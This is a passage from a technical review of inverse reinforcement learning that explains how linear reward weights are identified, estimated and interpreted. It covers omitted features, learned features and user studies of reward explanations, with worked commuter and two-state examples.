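The predicted change in visits is precise and hardly depends on the discount factor γ, but the rewards depend on it heavily, and the analyst has to assume its value. Each interval covers only sampling error for one assumed γ, so it understates the uncertainty when the patients' discount factor is unknown. The method can also give intervals for feature weights, by treating the weights as the best linear approximation to the reward. Those weights would also depend on γ and on the convention.

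### One reward or the whole set

When many rewards fit the expert's behaviour, a statistician can choose one as the target to estimate. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the expert's policy and then use a least-squares criterion to select one of these rewards. They bound the estimate's error when the data are a single long record of behaviour, in which successive observations depend on each other. But the estimate converges to the selected reward, which may not be the expert's own.

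The alternative is to estimate every compatible reward. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *How Does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that this cannot be done efficiently when there are many states, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The difficulty seems to arise because the formula for the rewards that fit a perfect optimiser depends on which actions the expert takes in each state, and the features don't reveal those actions.

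Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli propose scoring any candidate reward by how far the expert's return falls short of the best possible return under it. For a linear reward, the demonstrations are needed only to estimate the expert's feature expectations. The amount of data their algorithm needs does not grow with the number of states, but the algorithm only tests whether proposed weights are compatible with the expert's behaviour.

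### Asking about neglected features

As in the example of the new motorway, a different kind of demonstration can be more informative than many repetitions of the same kind. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) applies this idea to people who teach robots. Someone who guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and forget to keep it away from a laptop. The robot then cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or forgot about it.

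Their model gives each feature its own level of attention, bᵢ:

probability of a trajectory ∝ exp(Σᵢ bᵢwᵢφᵢ(trajectory)).

Behaviour depends only on bᵢwᵢ, the product of attention and weight, which is zero if either is zero. More demonstrations with the same lapse of attention would not show which one is zero.

The robot looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, because people tend to keep a feature steady when they are trying to control it. It compares this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who either attend to the feature or ignore it, and a language model screens out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then tells the person which feature's weight is uncertain and asks for new demonstrations. When fitting the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it asked about and on the original ones for the rest.

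In simulation, the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, and received up to five more. It generally behaved better after asking about the features it had flagged than after asking about random ones. When the neglected feature was height above the table, the robot did well from the start, but this was not evidence that it had learned the weight on height, because trajectories that were good on the other three features happened to keep the cup low.

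Twelve people then taught a real robot arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, showed what it had learned so far before asking, or named the neglected feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks in every condition. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward by the true quality of the trajectories it ranked highest, on a normalised scale. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell by 0.018 when it asked without comment and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned.

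Much of this advantage came from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. When it weighted them all equally, the score fell by 0.017 even if the robot had named the feature. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. People did change their demonstrations, though, letting the other features vary more once the robot had named one. Naming the feature didn't significantly reduce their workload, and only five of the twelve participants preferred it. The robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test the detection step.

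### Asking for preferences instead

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with questions about which of two trajectories a person prefers. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of trajectories from which it expects to learn the most about the weights. Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, so the questions concentrate on them.

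In simulations of two tasks, this starting point improved the score by 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard preference learning. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions.

The robot can also tell the person to focus on the neglected features when answering. In simulations with one neglected feature, this advice helped the robot at first, but the robot's performance declined as it asked more questions. A person who attends only to the distance from a bystander doesn't reveal how much that distance matters compared with the distance from the laptop, which is the main thing to learn for anyone who wants to interpret the weights.

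In another study, twelve more people each answered ten questions for each of two tasks under all four combinations of the standard or improved starting point, with or without the advice. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. The advice also made the questions easier to answer. But the robot received the true list of neglected features, so the results show how much good questions can help once those features have been correctly identified. In both studies, the score measured the quality of the chosen trajectories, not the error in each weight.

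### Showing and doing

People also change their behaviour when they know someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) models a teacher who prefers trajectories that would lead an observer to infer the right reward. Such a teacher may take a longer path than necessary if it rules out other explanations.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 60 people online and analysed data from 59. Participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and the other earned a bonus based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the researchers had identified in advance which way of entering the goal square best distinguished that goal from the others. The group whose bonus depended on a partner entered that way in an average of 1.82 out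 of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the other group.

The second experiment tested the recovery of feature weights, with data from 58 of 60 recruits. White tiles were always safe, but orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty. Participants completed all eight combinations, knowing each time which colours were safe. The group doing the task took efficient routes. If such a route avoids purple, an observer can't tell whether purple is dangerous or just out of the way. The group showing the task visited a greater variety of safe colours and sometimes moved back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times in the other group, and the two groups earned similar total scores.

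Ho and colleagues gave the trajectories to a standard maximum-likelihood algorithm, which assumes that the person is just doing the task. Overall, it recovered weights closer to the true ones from people who were showing the task than from people who were just doing it. They had restricted the weights on all tiles except the goal to be zero or negative. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have given coloured tiles positive weights to account for the back-and-forth movement.

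## Why are rewards made of features thought easier to interpret, and what does reading them require?

A reader can split a linear reward into one contribution per feature and see how much each adds to the total. Few other kinds of reward can be divided so cleanly. But even a precisely estimated weight means little unless the reader knows what the feature measures, its units, and which other features are in the model.

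### Sums, exchange rates and edits

The commuter's weights account for the choice between the two routes in three lines:

| Feature | Weight | Motorway minus back streets | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | −1 per minute | −4 | +4 |
| Toll | −2 per dollar | +3 | −6 |
| Turns | −0.5 per turn | −6 | +3 |
| Total | | | +1 |

The motorway scores one point higher because the time and turns it saves slightly outweigh the toll. Dividing one weight by another gives an exchange rate, here two minutes per dollar, so this driver would pay up to $30 to save an hour. The linear form makes this rate the same for the first minute as for the sixtieth. An analyst who doubts the rate is constant can add a feature such as minutes beyond the first thirty.

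A person can also change one weight without changing the others. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) recovered a reward with 12 weights for a simulated running robot, while the neural networks they compared it with had 609 parameters. As expected, doubling the weight on forward velocity raised the robot's average speed from 0.12 to 0.17, and halving it lowered the speed to 0.09. However, speeds varied widely within each condition, with standard deviations of 0.08 to 0.18.

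Rolland and colleagues give the usual argument that a linear reward is more interpretable "since the recovered parameters are associated with specific features". This is true of every reward written as w·φ, whatever the features are. It was true of the reward in their investing firm example, where two of the three weights were probably identifiable only because of rounding. The association helps people interpret a reward only if several further assumptions hold.

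Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that people use "interpretable" for different properties. One is that a person could work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time. Another is that each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning by itself. The commuter's reward has both properties. A linear reward with a thousand features lacks the first, and one built from anonymous or heavily processed features lacks the second, so Lipton argues that linear models are not automatically more interpretable than neural networks. It is also much harder to work out what an agent that maximises a reward will do than to calculate the reward of an action by hand.

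### Features that mean something to the reader

The running robot's reward is short and linear in its features, but most of those features are products of several measurements of the robot's body. Collecting the terms that contain forward velocity gives it the coefficient

1.59 − 0.03s₀ + 0.57s₁₁ − 0.06s₁₆ + 0.21s₀² + 0.21s₀s₁₁,

where s₀, s₁₁ and s₁₆ are three other measurements, each rescaled to have mean zero and standard deviation one. If s₁₁ is three standard deviations below its mean and the other two are at theirs, the coefficient is −0.12, and the reward penalises running forward.

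Baimukashev and colleagues say that the negative weights involving s₂ and s₁₆ resemble the penalty on motor effort in the robot's original reward. But s₂ and s₁₆ appear only in products with other measurements, so their effect on the reward changes sign when those measurements do. A reader can't tell whether the reward discourages a movement without knowing what the rest of the body is doing.

In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from what people want and look for features that measure it. They list a task's objectives and ask why each one matters. In their driving example, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, so one feature, trip duration in seconds, replaces both. Trip cost in dollars likewise replaces avoiding tolls and saving fuel. Passenger discomfort is harder to measure, and they suggest a satisfaction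 score, which has no natural unit.

These algorithms then drop features that others make redundant. If an algorithm already has every cause of an outcome among its features, it can leave out the outcome. This shortens the list but changes what the remaining weights mean. Suppose hard braking causes both discomfort and worn brake pads, and the final reward contains only hard braking. The weight on hard braking then covers discomfort, wear and any dislike of braking for its own sake. To interpret that weight, a reader needs to know which effects it includes.

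### Units and typical variation

A weight is measured in points of reward per unit of its feature. A driver who loses 0.002 points per metre loses 2 points per kilometre, so switching from metres to kilometres multiplies the weight by 1,000 without changing the driver's preferences. Exchange rates between features still describe the same trade-offs after the switch, as long as the analyst states their units.

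For the same reason, the feature with the largest weight may not matter most. In the table, the weight on a turn is half the weight on a minute, yet turns contribute almost as much to the choice because the routes differ by six turns and only four minutes. If the observer records the toll in cents, its weight becomes −0.02, the smallest of the three in magnitude, but its contribution remains −6. To compare features, a reader should multiply each weight by how much the feature typically varies.

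A feature's variation matters only across the options open to the expert. Tolls may differ greatly between cities, but if every route to work has the same toll, tolls don't affect which route the driver takes. The product of weight and variation therefore describes a person in a particular environment. If the city abolished tolls, the product would drop to zero, even though the driver would dislike paying them as much as before.

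Many analysts rescale every feature to standard deviation one before fitting, so each fitted weight is already multiplied by its feature's standard deviation. The weights then depend on the data set that supplied the standard deviations, and exchange rates between features are in standard deviations until someone converts them back to the original units. Subtracting the mean can also change what a feature represents. The running robot's reward contains −1.24s₉², where s₉ is a velocity. After centring, this term penalises departures from the average velocity in the data, which may not be zero.

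Another common step is to limit the length of the whole weight vector, which makes each estimated weight depend on the others. Merker and colleagues did this in their simulations of preference questions. When the answers concerned only the neglected features, the estimated weights on those features grew, and the limit forced the other weights to shrink even though the answers contained no information about them. A smaller weight on the laptop feature therefore did not mean that the simulated person cared less about the laptop.

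### With the other features held fixed

Haufe and colleagues (2014), in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*, showed that a linear model can give a large weight to a variable unrelated to its target. Neuroimaging researchers fit weights to recordings from many sensors to extract a brain signal. If one sensor picks up the signal plus noise, and a second picks up only the same noise, the best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second from the first. The second sensor therefore gets a weight of −1 even though it picks up none of the signal.

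The same thing can happen in a reward. Suppose a driver dislikes driving and is indifferent to stopping for coffee, and some routes pass a café. The observer's two features are total minutes and minutes spent at the café. Driving time is the difference between them, so the correct reward is

−1 × total minutes + 1 × café minutes.

The weight of +1 means that, *for a given total time*, another minute at the café is one minute less of driving. It is misleading only when read on its own, because it then seems to describe someone who enjoys coffee stops. The weights predict the driver's choices perfectly, and more data would not change them.

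Haufe and colleagues' remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the variables, which gives each variable's covariance with the recovered signal. If driving time and café time vary independently across trips, café minutes get a value of zero. But if a driver cares only about tolls and faster roads have higher tolls, minutes would covary with the reward even though the driver ignores them. The covariances depend on the road network, so an analyst can use them to catch a misreading of the weights but cannot treat them as preferences.

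Lipton similarly points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity.

### One value, or a stated range

All this assumes that the weight has a single value. If it lies in an unidentified direction, as in the L and R example, where even the sign of w_in was open, the number a program prints depends on its starting point or tie-breaking rule. When the data identify a weight but measure it poorly, an analyst should report an interval. For the driver whose minutes and kilometres nearly coincided, the data measured the sum of the two weights well but not their ratio. An analyst could report that an extra minute and an extra kilometre together lower the reward by about one point, without saying how much of that is due to each.

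Shi and Knox designed their method to report the full range of weights that fit a person's answers. It asks the person to compare two invented trips at a time, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. Someone who accepts two extra minutes to save a dollar, but refuses three, values a dollar at between two and three minutes. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features multiplied by the logarithm of the desired precision.

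One claimed advantage of this method is that the answers can never conflict. Each question cuts through the middle of the remaining set of weights, so some weights survive whichever way the person answers. But this also means that a careless answer can exclude the person's true weights without causing a contradiction, and the procedure will keep narrowing a set that doesn't contain them.

### What people understand when they see a reward

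Whether people can use a list of weights is an empirical question. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, distinguished feature-based explanations of a reward from behaviour-based ones. Feature-based explanations include the full list of weights, a list of the most important ones, and summaries that merge several features into one. Behaviour-based explanations include the robot's best and worst trajectories, and its actions in the states where a mistake would be most serious. They expected features to work better for simple rewards and behaviour for complex ones, since a person may not be able to keep many weights in mind or turn them into a plan.

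*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports experiments in which rewards with more features left people with a worse understanding and a higher workload. Showing the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity tested, although showing behaviour had been expected to work better for complex rewards. Summaries that merged features were the next most effective, and for complex rewards they lowered the workload, while full or nearly full information raised it.

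Someone who understands a reward's weights may still struggle to predict behaviour. In *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), a factor analysis of people's scores on several tests found two separate components. One reflects how closely a person's idea of the features and weights matches the robot's, and the other reflects how closely the behaviour the person would choose matches the robot's. Testing only one can therefore give a misleading picture of how well an explanation works.

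In one experiment in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023), 51 people saw simplified maps of the rewards on a five-by-five grid. Each map merged the squares into one to eight coloured regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others used groupings that had little to do with the reward. Participants then ranked features by importance and drew what they thought was the best path. The ranking score was the number of pairwise orderings shared by the participant's ranking and the true one, divided by the number that appeared in either. With three features, a ranking that reverses one pair scores 2/4, or 0.5. The path score was 1 for the best possible path and 0 for the worst.

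| | Reward falls off with distance from one square | Reward random on each square |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the map's error with the ranking score | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Correlation of the map's error with the path score | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Correlation of the map's complexity with workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

People did worse on both tests when the map was less accurate, though the link was weaker for planning a path than for ranking. In a second experiment, where 47 people saw rewards that depended on colour, the map's error still predicted the ranking score but not the path score. Sanneman and colleagues attribute this to the more complicated pictures.

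The ranking score also measures less than a reader of weights usually wants to know. Someone who thinks a dollar is worth ten minutes to the commuter, when it is worth two, can still put the features in the right order and get a perfect score. And because the researchers chose the rewards in these experiments, the results only show how well people understand a reward that is known to be correct. Interpreting a reward recovered from behaviour also requires judging whether it is correct, which is harder.

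Showing people an agent's expected future reward broken down by type, much like the contributions in the commuter's table, may not be enough on its own for them to understand the agent. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), 124 non-experts, split into four groups, watched an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing these contributions for each action, one saw maps of the parts of the input to which the agent's network was most sensitive, one saw both, and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither.

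Named features also give people and robots a shared vocabulary. In the preference study by Merker and colleagues, participants found the purpose of the robot's questions clearer and reported a lower workload when the robot named the feature it was uncertain about. They did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

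### Probing a reward that has no features to read

When the reward is a neural network, an analyst can test how its output depends on its input. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, computed which parts of the input most affected the output, formed a hypothesis about the rule the network had learned, and checked it with hand-made inputs. They gave the networks an easy task, predicting known rewards from labelled examples instead of inferring them from behaviour.

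One network learned the reward in a small grid where an agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal square, which it then covers. The sensitivity maps suggested that the network's output depended only on the goal in the later of two images, and not on the agent. Changing the number of goals showed that the network had learned to reward the absence of a visible goal. Its output was close to 1 when the goal was removed, as if the agent had reached it, and close to 0 when the agent reached one of two goals, because the other was still visible.

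An agent trained on this faulty reward still did about as well in a grid with two goals as one trained on the true reward. The outputs had changed a great deal without changing the best behaviour, as can happen when rewards differ by a shaping term. Michaud and colleagues conclude that such tools can detect changes in a reward that don't affect behaviour. The fault would matter in a grid containing an object that erased the goals, because the agent would head for that object. In the video game Seaquest, another network relied on the score display, which changes when the player scores.

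Named features would make the first mistake easy to spot, but they don't prevent mistakes of this kind. Michaud and colleagues mention a hypothetical car that learns to value braking when the dashboard brake light is on. A linear reward could contain that same feature, with a clear name and a well-measured weight.

### Decision trees

A decision tree is transparent in a different way, because a reader can follow its yes-or-no questions to a final reward. It can easily express that tolls matter only when the driver is not late. However, it has no single exchange rate between features, and its output jumps at each threshold. According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos fitted trees to existing reward functions and used them to rank the features. Michaud and colleagues prefer to examine the reward directly, because a simplified copy may leave out the fault an auditor is looking for.

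Kalra and Brown (2024), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoid the copy by learning the tree directly from people's preferences. Each question in the tree sends an input down both branches in varying proportions, which makes training possible. They describe a tension between keeping these blended outputs, which help an agent learn, and following only the most likely branch, which is easier to read.

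### The simplest equivalent reward

Since many rewards lead to the same behaviour, an analyst can also look for the one that is easiest to read. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, take a learned reward and search for the function v that makes

r(s,a,s′) + v(s) − γv(s′)

as simple as possible, where s′ is the state the agent actually reaches. The change is a shaping term whatever the transition dynamics are, so the new reward has the same optimal policies in any environment with the same discount factor. They tried two measures of simplicity. One favours rewards close to zero, and the other favours rewards that change little from one step to the next.

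On a ten-by-ten grid, Jenner and Gleave disguised simple rewards by adding shaping terms, including a random one, and their search recovered something close to the originals. The search made much less difference to rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences, which remained noisy. They infer that this noise is mostly real error, since shaping could not remove it. An auditor can therefore ignore differences that disappear under the search and investigate those that remain.

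If an analyst searching among equivalent rewards adds a shaping term outside the feature span to a linear reward, the result is no longer a weighted sum of the named features. To keep it in that form, the analyst would have to change the weights only along their unidentified directions.

The simplest equivalent reward need not be the expert's. Take the agent that moves between L and R with γ = 0.5 and weights (0, 2), which gets 2 points whenever it is in R and nothing for arriving there. If all four moves count equally, the equivalent reward with the smallest average size is the one in the last column:

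| Move | Agent's own reward | Simplest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| L → L | 0 | −2/3 |
| L → R | 0 | 0 |
| R → L | 2 | 0 |
| R → R | 2 | 2/3 |
| Average size | 1 | 1/3 |

Apart from a constant, the simplified reward puts a weight of 2/3 on both arriving in R and being there. It describes an agent that cares equally about both, whereas the real agent is indifferent to arriving. Measuring simplicity by how little the reward changes between steps selects the same reward up to a constant, so agreement between the two measures is not evidence that the result is correct. The agents with weights (1, 0) and (2, −2) behave identically to the real agent, and the search would return the same reward for them too.

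Choosing the simplest reward identifies the expert's reward only if the expert's reward is the simplest, as it was in the most successful tests with disguised rewards. Jenner and Gleave simplify rewards to make them easier to inspect. They suggest showing people several simplified versions of a reward because no single measure captures what makes one easy to understand.

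## What happens when the feature list is incomplete or learned?

Identification theorems assume that the expert's reward is a linear combination of the listed features. If the expert also cares about something missing from the list, the fitted weights describe the linear combination that best explains the expert's behaviour. Even if these weights are unique, precise and fit the behaviour perfectly, they can misdescribe what the expert wants. Using a longer feature list, or one learned from data, makes omissions less likely but can make the weights harder to trust or interpret.

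### A perfect fit with the wrong feature

Suppose the agent that moves between L and R has a weight of 1 on arriving in R and doesn't care about being there. An analyst lists only one feature, "is in R". As shown earlier, the agent's behaviour at γ = 0.5 then fixes the weight at 2. With that weight, the model chooses R 73.1 per cent of the time from both L and R, exactly as the agent does. More data from the same agent would therefore make the analyst more confident in the model without revealing that it has the wrong feature.

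The error appears when the discount factor changes. At γ = 0.9 the fitted reward predicts log-odds of 1.8 for R, so it predicts that the agent will choose R 85.8 per cent of the time. An agent with the true reward still chooses R 73.1 per cent of the time, because it gets its point immediately and γ doesn't affect the point's value.

At γ = 0.5, the true reward and the fitted one differ by a shaping term, so we cannot tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. The identification result rules out other weights on the feature "is in R", but it does not rule out rewards that use other features.

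Now suppose the analyst watches two agents with the true reward, one with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9, and fits a single weight to both by maximum likelihood. No value of w_in gives 73.1 per cent for both agents, so the misfit reveals that something is wrong. The best compromise depends on how many decisions come from each agent:

| Share of decisions from the agent with γ = 0.5 | Fitted w_in | Predicted choice of R, γ = 0.5 | Predicted choice of R, γ = 0.9 |
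|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | 73.1% | 85.8% |
| 90% | 1.80 | 71.0% | 83.4% |
| 50% | 1.34 | 66.2% | 77.0% |
| 0% | 1.11 | 63.5% | 73.1% |

The agents want the same thing in every row. Only the sample changes, but the fitted weight nearly halves.

### What the closest fit means

For a reward outside the span, the documentation of EconIRL describes the fitted weights as a weighted least-squares projection. Suppose the analyst has removed the shaping freedom and knows how much the reward of each action differs from that of a reference action. Let y be the list of these differences and X the matrix of the corresponding differences in features. If no weights satisfy Xw = y exactly, the closest ones minimise (y − Xw)ᵀW(y − Xw), where the matrix W sets how much each state and action counts. Setting the derivative to zero gives

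ŵ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy.

To see what a missing feature does, let z be its differences between actions and c its true weight. Then y = Xw + cz, and substituting gives

ŵ = w + c(XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWz.

The extra term, which statisticians call omitted-variable bias, is c times the coefficients from a regression of the missing feature on the listed ones. It is zero only if the missing feature has no linear relationship with the listed features in the situations that count.

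Suppose a driver loses 1 point per minute and 2 points per dollar, but an analyst lists only minutes as a feature. At one junction, the faster road saves four minutes and has a one-dollar toll, so it is worth 2 points more than the slower road. At another, the faster road saves the same four minutes and is free, so it is worth 4 points more. A minute therefore seems to count for −0.5 at the toll junction and −1 at the free one. The fitted weight on minutes is −0.55 if the toll junction has 90 per cent of the total weight in W, and −0.95 if it has 10 per cent.

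For the maximum-entropy method, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that unlimited data lead to the weights that minimise

D_KL(expert's trajectories, trajectories under w),

the KL divergence from the expert's distribution over trajectories to the model's. This is also approximately a least-squares fit when the part of the reward that the features cannot reproduce is small. Call that part e. By the same argument as for a small change in the weights, the divergence is about

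(1/2λ²) Σₜ E[A_e(sₜ,aₜ)²],

where A_e is the advantage of e. Each situation counts in proportion to how often the expert meets it. A shaping term has zero advantage, so it adds nothing to the divergence, which explains the perfect fit for L and R.

Comparing the fitted model's feature expectations with the expert's is a common check, but it cannot detect a missing feature. The derivative of the fitting objective is the model's feature expectations minus the expert's, and it is zero at the minimum. So unless a limit on the size of the weights prevents this, the model reproduces the expert's average total of every listed feature, however many others are missing. In the example with minutes alone, a simulated driver would spend as long on the road as the real one, on average. To detect the omission, the analyst would have to compare something outside the list, such as tolls paid or the choices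 at each junction.

More data does not solve the problem either. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the divergence between the expert and the fitted model by a multiple of the smallest divergence that any weights in the span can achieve, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. More trajectories reduce only the second term. The standard errors also need a different formula. The covariance λH⁻¹/n holds when the model is right and the dynamics are deterministic, but in general the covariance is H⁻¹GH⁻¹/n, where G is the covariance matrix of the expert's feature totals. Even this formula measures uncertainty about the closest fit, which may be far from the expert's own weights.

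### When a long list contains the wrong features

An analyst worried about leaving out a feature could include every available measurement and use the data to infer which ones matter. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on three simulated robot tasks. They used comparisons between trajectories instead of demonstrations, and neural networks instead of weighted sums, but the problem they found can also affect linear rewards.

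Tien and colleagues trained reward networks on 52,326 pairs of trajectories, labelling the better one in each pair according to a known true reward. The networks received all the information needed to compute that reward, along with irrelevant measurements. The researchers tested the learned rewards on 1,770 new pairs, then trained robots to maximise those rewards.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Robot's success with the learned reward | Robot's success with the true reward |
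|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These unsuccessful robots scored higher on the learned rewards than the robots trained on the true reward did, so the training had worked, but on the wrong objective.

In the feeding task, most training trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth predicted success about as well as the distance between them. The network learned to reward the signed difference, which keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In the reaching task, fast-moving joints were associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and the robot folded its arm and spun. These behaviours were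 rare or absent in the comparisons, so high accuracy on similar comparisons could not rule them out. In another experiment, which used noisy preferences, a robot trained on a reward with 99.5 per cent validation accuracy performed worse than one trained on a reward with 98.5 per cent.

The same thing happens in the video game CoinRun, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses as an example. In training, the coin is always on the right, so an agent may learn to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. An analyst who watched an expert play these levels and listed "distance moved to the right" as the only feature might find that it explained the expert's play very well.

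When Tien and colleagues removed the irrelevant measurements, the reaching robot did much better, and the more of them they left in, the worse it did. Removing irrelevant measurements did not help in the feeding task, because the misleading signed difference there came from a measurement that the true reward depends on.

Leaving out a relevant measurement was worse. In a separate comparison on the feeding task, the robot succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time when the reward network's inputs included everything relevant, and 4.0 per cent when they left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. The network had put too much weight on the distance to the mouth, and some on a joint angle and two motor commands that are not part of the true reward. Omitted-variable bias would look like this in a larger model. A robot trained on the *true* reward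 succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time without observing the food, so learning a reward may require measurements that the robot doesn't need to perform the task.

Having all the relevant measurements may not be enough either. In the scratching task, more data, a larger network, perfect preferences and removing irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a robot that could scratch the itch. Its performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The network could in principle have computed that feature from its other inputs, but had not learned to.

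### Detecting that something is missing

If no weights on the listed features explain what a person does, the person's behaviour looks random under the model. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this as a warning sign that a feature may be missing in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. Their robot estimates the temperature λ together with the weights. Since behaviour determines only w/λ, they restrict the weight vector to length one. A low estimate of λ means that some weights explain the person well, and a high estimate for every weight vector suggests that a feature is missing. They call 1/λ the robot's confidence.

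Twelve people guided a robot arm with a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. The results depended on what the researchers asked people to do:

- **Avoid the laptop.** Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. Pooling all 12 lowered the most likely value of 1/λ from about 100, for one good demonstration, to about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot still found the correct weights.
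- **Keep the cup away from your body.** The robot had no feature for this. It found all weight vectors about equally likely, with low confidence in each.
- **Keep the cup away from your body, from a different starting point.** Some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop. From one of these, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.
- **Keep the cup close to the table.** The robot had this feature, but a single demonstration did not clearly reveal it. The best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once, and most people lowered the cup gradually. All 12 demonstrations together did identify it.

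High confidence therefore doesn't prove that the list is complete. Confidence may also be low when the list is complete, because people may not behave as the model expects. The test does particularly badly in the L and R example. With weights of length one, the correct feature "arrives in R" gives λ = 1 and the wrong feature "is in R" gives λ = 0.5, so the wrong feature would receive twice as much confidence.

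Bobu and colleagues also applied the idea to people who correct a robot by pushing it while it works. They compared each push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount. A push that took much more effort than this was probably meant to change something else. In a test with 12 people, the estimated confidence was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017).

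Another 12 people then corrected two versions of the robot, one that learned from every push and a more cautious one that learned less from pushes its features explained poorly. People corrected either the cup's height above the table or its angle. When the robot had a feature for what they were correcting, the two versions did not differ significantly. When it lacked that feature, the cautious version ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour (p = 0.001 for the two tasks together). It avoided putting weight on the wrong features, but it could not learn what the person wanted.

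### Teaching one feature at a time

Once a robot has detected that a feature is missing, a person can help to teach it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let people teach a feature separately from its weight. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person places the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The paper calls this path a feature trace. Every earlier state should have a higher feature value than every later one, so even a short trace is informative. A trace of 31 states, about the average length in the paper's experiments, gives 465 ordered pairs.

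A neural network φ learns the feature by maximising the modelled probability of each correct ordering,

P(s has a higher value than s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

A second part of the objective encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The robot then rescales the features so that their weights are comparable, and learns the weights from demonstrations or corrections by maximum-entropy methods.

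Four traces from an expert on a real robot arm were enough to learn a good feature for height above the table or for closeness to a laptop. A feature that penalised passing between two objects needed more. Twelve people with technical backgrounds each taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature. Their features had far smaller errors than untrained networks. The errors were not significantly larger than those of features learned from expert traces (p = 0.096), but a study this small could miss a moderate difference.

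The researchers also removed one feature from the robot's list and compared learning it from traces with training a neural-network reward on demonstrations that contained more data. When an expert taught the robot, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true ones across the arm's range of positions. In a separate comparison, the robot started with no features and learned all of them from traces. This approach outperformed the neural network most of the time, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

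Traces make a learned feature easier to name, but two limits affect its weight. First, traces fix the order of the feature's values but not their spacing. If the network's output falls faster over the first ten centimetres from the laptop than over the next ten, the reward will treat the first ten as more important, whether or not the person does. Second, irrelevant inputs made the networks harder to train. When Bobu and colleagues gave them both positions and orientations, accidental correlations made training surprisingly difficult, so they used only one kind of input for each feature.

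A simpler way to find out which features matter is to ask people directly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* has people say which features of an example they prefer, in addition to making the usual choice between two examples. In visual and language tasks, this led to accurate rewards with fewer comparisons. The answers can help separate features that occur together in the examples, provided people know which one they are responding to.

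### Selecting features automatically

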